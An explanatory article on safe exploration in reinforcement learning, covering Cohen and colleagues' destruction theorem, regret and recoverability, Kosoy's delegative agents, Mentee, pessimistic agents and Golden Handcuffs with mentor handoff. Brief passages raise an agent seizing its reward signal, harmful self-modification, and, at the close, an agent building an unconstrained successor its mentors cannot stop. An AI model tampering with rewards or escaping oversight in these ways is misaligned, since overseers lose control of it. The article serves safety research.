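Under the theorem, the agent can escape destruction if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated". They concede that the word would be odd for a chess program, which never had the means to destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot normally has many ways to do so, and could not lose them all without losing a great deal of other ability. They note that psychiatric hospitals know patients could use even a pen to destroy themselves.

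For an agent locked in an empty room, the word fits. But the formal definition also covers agents that are simply getting safer. Suppose repeated repairs make an agent sturdier, so that the most dangerous thing it can do carries a risk of 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on. The chance of surviving every attempt is then

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{16}\right)\cdots = \tfrac{1}{2} .$$

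No fixed ε lies below all these risks, so destruction counts as inaccessible. With probability one half, this agent tries everything forever and comes to no harm, and it need not have lost any useful ability. Real dangers may not shrink this fast, but the theorem does not rule out that they could. "Destroyed or incapacitated" is therefore somewhat grimmer than the mathematics supports.

### Why the theorem gives no date

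The lemma shows that the agent repeats every plan infinitely often, but not how soon or how frequently. Suppose that at each step t the agent has a probability of 1/t of trying something that is fatal 1 per cent of the time. Those probabilities add up to infinity, so it will eventually die. But its chance of surviving until step T is roughly T<sup>−0.01</sup>, which falls to one half only at about step 10<sup>30</sup>. At a million steps a second, reaching that step would take about three million times the present age of the universe.

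Another agent could meet the same standard and kill itself on the first day. The theorem is compatible with both outcomes, so it can't show how dangerous a particular agent would be over any period that matters in practice. Estimating that would require knowing the agent's actual exploration schedule and the risks it faces.

### What if there is a heaven?

The No Heaven assumption still allows the agent to receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as the rewards over its effective horizon are not nearly all maximal. For example, if every second reward is 1 and the rest are 0, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 never has a value above 0.53.

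The proof fails without this assumption. An agent whose value is already close to 1 has almost nothing to gain from another attempt, whatever world it is in, so it can stop exploring and still be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues imagine operators who decide to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and have designed it to recognise this. Such an agent could stop exploring, but that would more or less freeze its policy. An agent that seized control of its reward signal and fixed it at 1 would also be in heaven, so this exception is not very reassuring.

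Rejecting the assumption would not protect the known agents either. According to Cohen and colleagues, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq try everything whether or not a heaven is accessible. High rewards alone do not stop their exploration.

### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

Most of reinforcement learning assumes that the environment has no traps. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* notes that many leading algorithms assume an ergodic Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can try everything without permanent harm. This assumption is reasonable for a program learning a video game that restarts after every loss.

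Cohen and colleagues object to assuming that every mistake is reversible in the real world. An algorithm designed for noise that follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise doesn't, but one designed on the assumption that every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically if one is not, because its design disregards the possibility of catastrophe.

The assumption also makes stronger guarantees possible. An agent's regret after m steps is the expected reward it has missed compared with the best policy it could have followed from the start:

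$$R_m(\pi,\mu) = \sup_{\pi'}\mathbb{E}^{\pi'}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{m} r_t\right] .$$

Regret is sublinear if regret divided by the number of steps, m, approaches zero as m grows. Falling into a trap counts as a failure under this measure, unlike under asymptotic optimality, because regret is measured against the best policy from the first step.

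No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in all computable environments. Suppose that in one world the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and that in another the doors are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess. If it chooses left with probability p, its expected regret over m steps is (1 − p)m in the first world and pm in the second, so it is at least m/2 in one of them.

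Leike and colleagues therefore added a recoverability assumption in their 2016 paper on Thompson sampling. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the agent's expected value from then on approaches what it would have been under the best policy all along. They proved that any agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean, as Thompson sampling is, has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment. The result also requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

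Recoverability depends on the agent's horizon as well as on the world. Suppose bad behaviour can leave an agent ten steps away from the only source of reward, which gives a reward of 1 at every step. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the walk back reduces the value the agent can obtain by about 65 per cent, however late this happens, so the environment is not recoverable. If the horizon keeps growing, the ten-step delay becomes negligible and the same environment is recoverable.

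Cohen and colleagues write that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments were already well known to fall into traps if there are any. Their theorem is more surprising because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement. It requires an agent only to do as well as it still can, yet even that is enough to lead the agent into a trap.

### Agents that rule more out

Cohen and colleagues prove their theorem only for asymptotically optimal agents, though they write that their results apply to any agent that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive probability, but it is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. AIXI can consider it possible that jumping would let it fly and still decline to jump, because it weights the reward by its probability. Cohen and colleagues think it seems reasonable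 for AIXI to stop exploring when further exploration is not worth the risk.

But AIXI's caution depends on its prior. If its prior strongly favoured Dai's world, where blowing up the sun brings great benefits, it would try to blow up the sun. The theorem does not apply to Bayes-optimal agents, so it leaves open whether a particular one is safe.

The theorem does not directly cover any program that could run on a computer either, since no computable policy is strongly optimal in every computable environment. But the proof that an agent must keep jumping uses only a small part of that class, namely the real world and altered copies of it in which some later jump leads to heaven. An agent with a much narrower set of hypotheses will also keep jumping if that set includes these copies and the agent is guaranteed to become optimal in all of them.

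The argument fails if the agent's designers leave the copies out of the set of worlds it considers. An agent that starts out certain that falls are harmful can become optimal in every world it considers without ever jumping. But its guarantee covers only those worlds. If its designers have wrongly ruled something out, it may miss an opportunity, or walk into a danger that none of its hypotheses includes.

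Several of the approaches to safe exploration that Cohen and colleagues review also depend on prior knowledge. Some agents explore in a simulator, which has to represent the dangers accurately. Others take only actions that they can probably reverse, so they need some idea of what an action does before they try it. Cohen is blunter in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a short post introducing the paper, and writes, "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen would have a person or some other trusted entity explore on the agent's behalf.

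## Agents that leave exploration to a trusted mentor

Under that post, a reader asked Cohen why the lesson was not to prefer Bayes-optimality to asymptotic optimality. Cohen replied that the simplest kind of "parented" agent is Bayes-optimal, but it still needs a parent because how much it explores and learns depends on its prior. Cohen thought such an agent would strike a better balance between learning and staying safe than an asymptotically optimal one, though not necessarily the right balance. A mentor can guide it towards situations where learning and safety conflict less.

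Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic in the ways that matter, so that the child may break an arm but not its neck. When the parents step back, the child should know enough to tell which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

Another reader thought that some exploration is safe without a mentor. People try new foods without knowing whether they will like them, but they are confident that the food won't kill them because they already know a good deal about food. An agent that starts out ignorant has to get such knowledge from somewhere.

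### Kosoy on learning with traps

Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI when this work appeared, regards traps (actions that do irreversible long-term damage) as central to the risk from AI. Attacks on the user, corruption of the reward channel and harmful self-modification can all be modelled as traps.

Kosoy also uses a different limit from Lattimore and Hutter. They follow one agent as time passes, while Kosoy compares agents that care about ever longer futures, letting the discount factor γ approach 1, and counts their losses from the first step. A prior is learnable in this sense if some algorithm's expected regret, as a share of the total reward available, tends to zero.

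A generic prior that includes traps is not learnable, for the same reason that nobody can guarantee picking the right one of two unmarked doors. An agent could still aim for Bayes-optimality, but computing the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so no known method stays fast as those numbers grow.

Some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can find the traps through experiments it already knows are safe. Kosoy sketched an agent that starts with actions that are safe under all its hypotheses. The results rule out some hypotheses, which may leave more actions that are safe under all the remaining ones, and the agent repeats the process. It is optimistic when an error would do little harm, but pessimistic when the harm could be serious.

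### Can an asymptotically optimal agent avoid disaster?

In an online discussion of Kosoy's research agenda, a critic doubted that any agent of this kind would be safe in our world. Kosoy had suggested that humanity survives partly because its environment is favourable, in that a small group can rarely ruin everything and people may learn enough at each stage of exploration to make the next one safe.

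The critic replied that people avoid nuclear war by thinking ahead, since they could not learn to avoid it by trial and error. If an agent using Thompson sampling gave a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be beneficial, it would have a 5 per cent chance of starting one in each learning period. The critic expected a roughly Bayesian agent to have a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes, but did not think anything asymptotically optimal could be both useful and reasonably likely to avoid them.

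Kosoy answered that the agent could discard the pro-war hypothesis first. Its initial policy would lean towards peace, so it would lose value much faster if that hypothesis were true. This was only an idea for a theorem. Kosoy then raised a version of the two-door problem and asked what assumption could exclude such cases. The critic would exclude neither possibility and have the agent maximise expected utility.

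Kosoy resisted this for two main reasons. First, Bayes-optimality seems infeasible to compute in general, even approximately, while efficient methods exist for some learnable classes. Second, Bayesian agents with simple priors suffer from what Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". An agent that thinks lifting its left arm may well send it to hell will never lift the arm and find out otherwise. This is a more natural form of the dogmatic prior problem.

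The critic's agent needs a prior that suits our world, while Kosoy's agent has to be in an environment it can handle. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning supplies some of the missing knowledge through a person, so nobody has to write that knowledge down as a formula.

### Delegating single actions

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets an agent hand individual decisions to a mentor, called the "advisor". The method is intended for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, where mistakes can be fatal and no simulation is realistic enough for training.

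The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how an environment with finitely many states responds to actions and also how the mentor behaves there. The mentor must be "sane", which involves two conditions:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best achievable long-run value, so it never enters a trap.
- In every state, it has a probability of more than some fixed ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run.

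With ε = 0.01, the mentor can make poor choices almost 99 per cent of the time, as long as their effects are reversible.

The agent works in intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the agent takes the action, which is safe because a sane mentor never does anything unsafe. Otherwise the agent delegates to the mentor, watches what the mentor does and updates its beliefs. It permanently drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

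In the two-door problem, the agent needs to delegate to the mentor only once to learn which door is good, because a sane mentor never opens the bad one.

Kosoy proves that the regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most

$$C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where C is a constant and Ξ depends on the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, ε and the cost of reversible mistakes. The number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)<sup>−1/4</sup>. If the agent's horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on its average loss falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations rises about tenfold. Doubling the number of hypotheses roughly triples the bound on regret.

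Regret compares the agent with the best policy from the first step onward, so it includes the full loss from entering a trap. As far as Kosoy knew, no one had previously proved a regret bound for an agent that relies on prior knowledge or human help to avoid traps. The agent also has to do more than imitate its mentor. In a bandit problem, where no lever is a trap, even a mentor that pulls levers at random can be sane, and an agent that always delegated would earn no more than that mentor.

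The theorem covers only finite lists of environments with finitely many states, and the designer must tune the algorithm to a particular discount factor in advance. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2019), acknowledges "many unrealistic simplifying assumptions" and describes two extensions. In the first, nothing corrupts the agent's reward or advice channel under certain assumptions, and even the mentor cannot lead the agent into a corrupt state. In the second, the agent can limit catastrophes that the mentor could not have handled alone.

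### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee in response to their destruction theorem. Mentee does not need a finite list of states. Its hypotheses include every computable environment, whether deterministic or random, and it has a second set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy. It usually acts as a Bayes-optimal agent would, but when it explores, it lets the mentor choose the action.

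Mentee decides when to defer much as Inq decides when to explore, except that it estimates how much it would learn about both the world and the mentor by letting the mentor take control for a period. As it has less left to learn, its probability of deferring tends to zero.

The second theorem says that, in the limit, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\text{Mentee}}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

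Once Mentee has almost nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict the rewards of both the mentor's policy and its own. It would therefore switch to the mentor's policy if that policy were better. The proof requires a bounded horizon.

Leaving exploration to a mentor repairs much of the damage that a dogmatic prior can do. Suppose Mentee's prior ties it to a policy worth 0.02 by predicting disaster if it deviates, while the mentor's policy is worth 0.5. The mentor deviates, no disaster follows, and Mentee ends up with a value of at least about 0.5. If the mentor follows the same bad policy, though, Mentee may never learn that a better one exists.

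Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

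Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and the mentor. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 per cent of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. The test favoured Mentee because the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger. But it shows that an agent can learn to collect rewards even when its mentor is merely careful.

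Mentee's theorem does not guarantee that the agent is safe overall. If Mentee falls into a trap, the theorem only requires it to do as well as the mentor would do there. Cohen and colleagues write that "at least its exploration is safe", but they accept that Mentee might destroy itself while exploiting if it wrongly extends what it has learned to a new situation.

### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020) address that remaining danger in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent selects its most probable models of the world, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy whose worst-case value across those models is highest.

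Suppose a familiar route is worth 0.5 under every model. A new shortcut is worth 0.9 under a model with a probability of 90 per cent and 0.1 under one with a probability of 8 per cent. An agent that maximises expected value takes the shortcut. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to include both models, so its worst case for the shortcut is 0.1 and it stays on the familiar route. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first model and takes the shortcut.

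Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also has a mentor. At each step it samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the probability of deferring tends to zero and the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is.

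The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E in a suitable class, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)} .$$

Here μ<sub>E</sub> is a copy of the true world, except that all rewards are 0 from the moment E happens, and w(μ<sub>E</sub>) is its prior probability. Until E happens, the copy predicts as well as the true world does, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

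This argument mirrors the proof of the "Try Everything" lemma, with hell in place of heaven. A sufficiently pessimistic agent never makes the first jump, in case it leads to hell. This hell resembles the punishing world in the dogmatic prior, but here the mentor can still make the jump, and the agent learns from what follows.

The designers need a high β, though they do not need to know how to describe E. If the copy has a prior probability of one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the risk below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the agent would then have much more confidence in the true world when it starts making its own decisions.

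### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) presents the latest agent in this line, which is pessimistic without using a worst-case rule. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designer chooses. After long experience of good rewards, the agent judges that it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

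The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy for this prior, except that a mentor takes over whenever the highest expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, that expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is enough for the mentor to take over.

Under a universal prior, simple new events raise such fears automatically. The prior includes worlds that match all past experience until some event E happens and then pay −L forever. The shorter the program that recognises E, the more weight these worlds get. If K(E) is the length of the shortest such program in bits and C is a constant, the safety guarantee holds when

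$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C} .$$

The optimising policy then never triggers E until a mentor has done so. A larger L requires more precedents. If L is a thousand times this minimum, E must have happened at least 36 times before the optimising policy can trigger it.

Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step t, a mentor takes over with probability t<sup>−1/3</sup>, for about ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a takeover around step one million lasts about 23 steps, and mentors choose roughly a fifth of the actions. Around step one billion, they choose about 3 per cent.

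Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor over the first T steps is sublinear, of order T<sup>2/3+ε</sup> for any ε above zero. Regret here is the number of steps at which the agent's value falls short by ε or more of that of the best mentor among those it samples often enough. Ignoring constants and the ε in the exponent, that would be about 10,000 steps in the first million and one million in the first billion. Unlike Kosoy's regret, which measures losses against the best policy from the start, this regret compares the agent with its mentors from its current situation. The result alone would therefore not penalise the agent for entering a trap, so protection from traps has to come from the safety guarantee.

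Cohen and Hutter proved only that the pessimistic agent of 2020 eventually matches a single mentor, and they gave no rate. Its rule for deferring is more complicated than the new agent's. Its safety bound also gets worse as the true environment gets more complex, whereas the condition on L doesn't depend on the true environment. The new agent is close to what Cohen described in reply to the reader's question, since it simply maximises expected value whenever a mentor is not in control.

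### What the guarantees require

All four agents need a mentor that avoids the relevant traps, but the mentor does not have to recognise every danger. A pilot can fly safely without being able to list every control sequence that would crash the plane. Kosoy's result, unlike the other three, also requires the mentor to have some chance of acting optimally in every state.

A critic of delegative reinforcement learning asked whether such a mentor would still act sensibly once the AI had changed the world around it. If the AI has half-built a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors may not know what to do next. Kosoy suggested that the mentor keep a diary of its reasoning. The AI would learn to keep one too, because the mentor would never build a reactor without an explanation to read. The critic thought this effectively assumed that the AI is transparent. Ebtekar and Cohen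 leave a similar problem open, since each of their mentors inherits whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have created.

The agent's prior must also give the true environment a positive probability. A universal prior does this if the world is computable, but no computer can run an agent that uses one. Cohen and Hutter's theorem also holds for narrower classes of environments, limited by computing time and memory. The true environment and the task of recognising E must then both fit within those limits, and the resulting algorithm is still very slow.

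For Golden Handcuffs, the danger must also be simple, meaning that a short program can detect it from the agent's actions, observations and rewards. "Someone gets hurt" is short in English, but a program that detects it from camera images may be long. Even for a program of 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters, L must be more than 10<sup>301</sup>. The bound on how often mentors step in for safety is proportional to L, so a bound that large would allow a mentor to be in control for any realistic lifetime. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether a workable compromise exists.

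Harmless novelty can also make the agent hand control to a mentor. "The millionth step" is a very simple event that has never happened before, so with a large enough L the agent defers at step one million. More seriously, if a good outcome is simple to recognise but beyond the mentors' abilities, the agent will not bring it about either. The agent might also build a successor without these constraints, and a mentor who took control of the original might then be unable to stop the successor.
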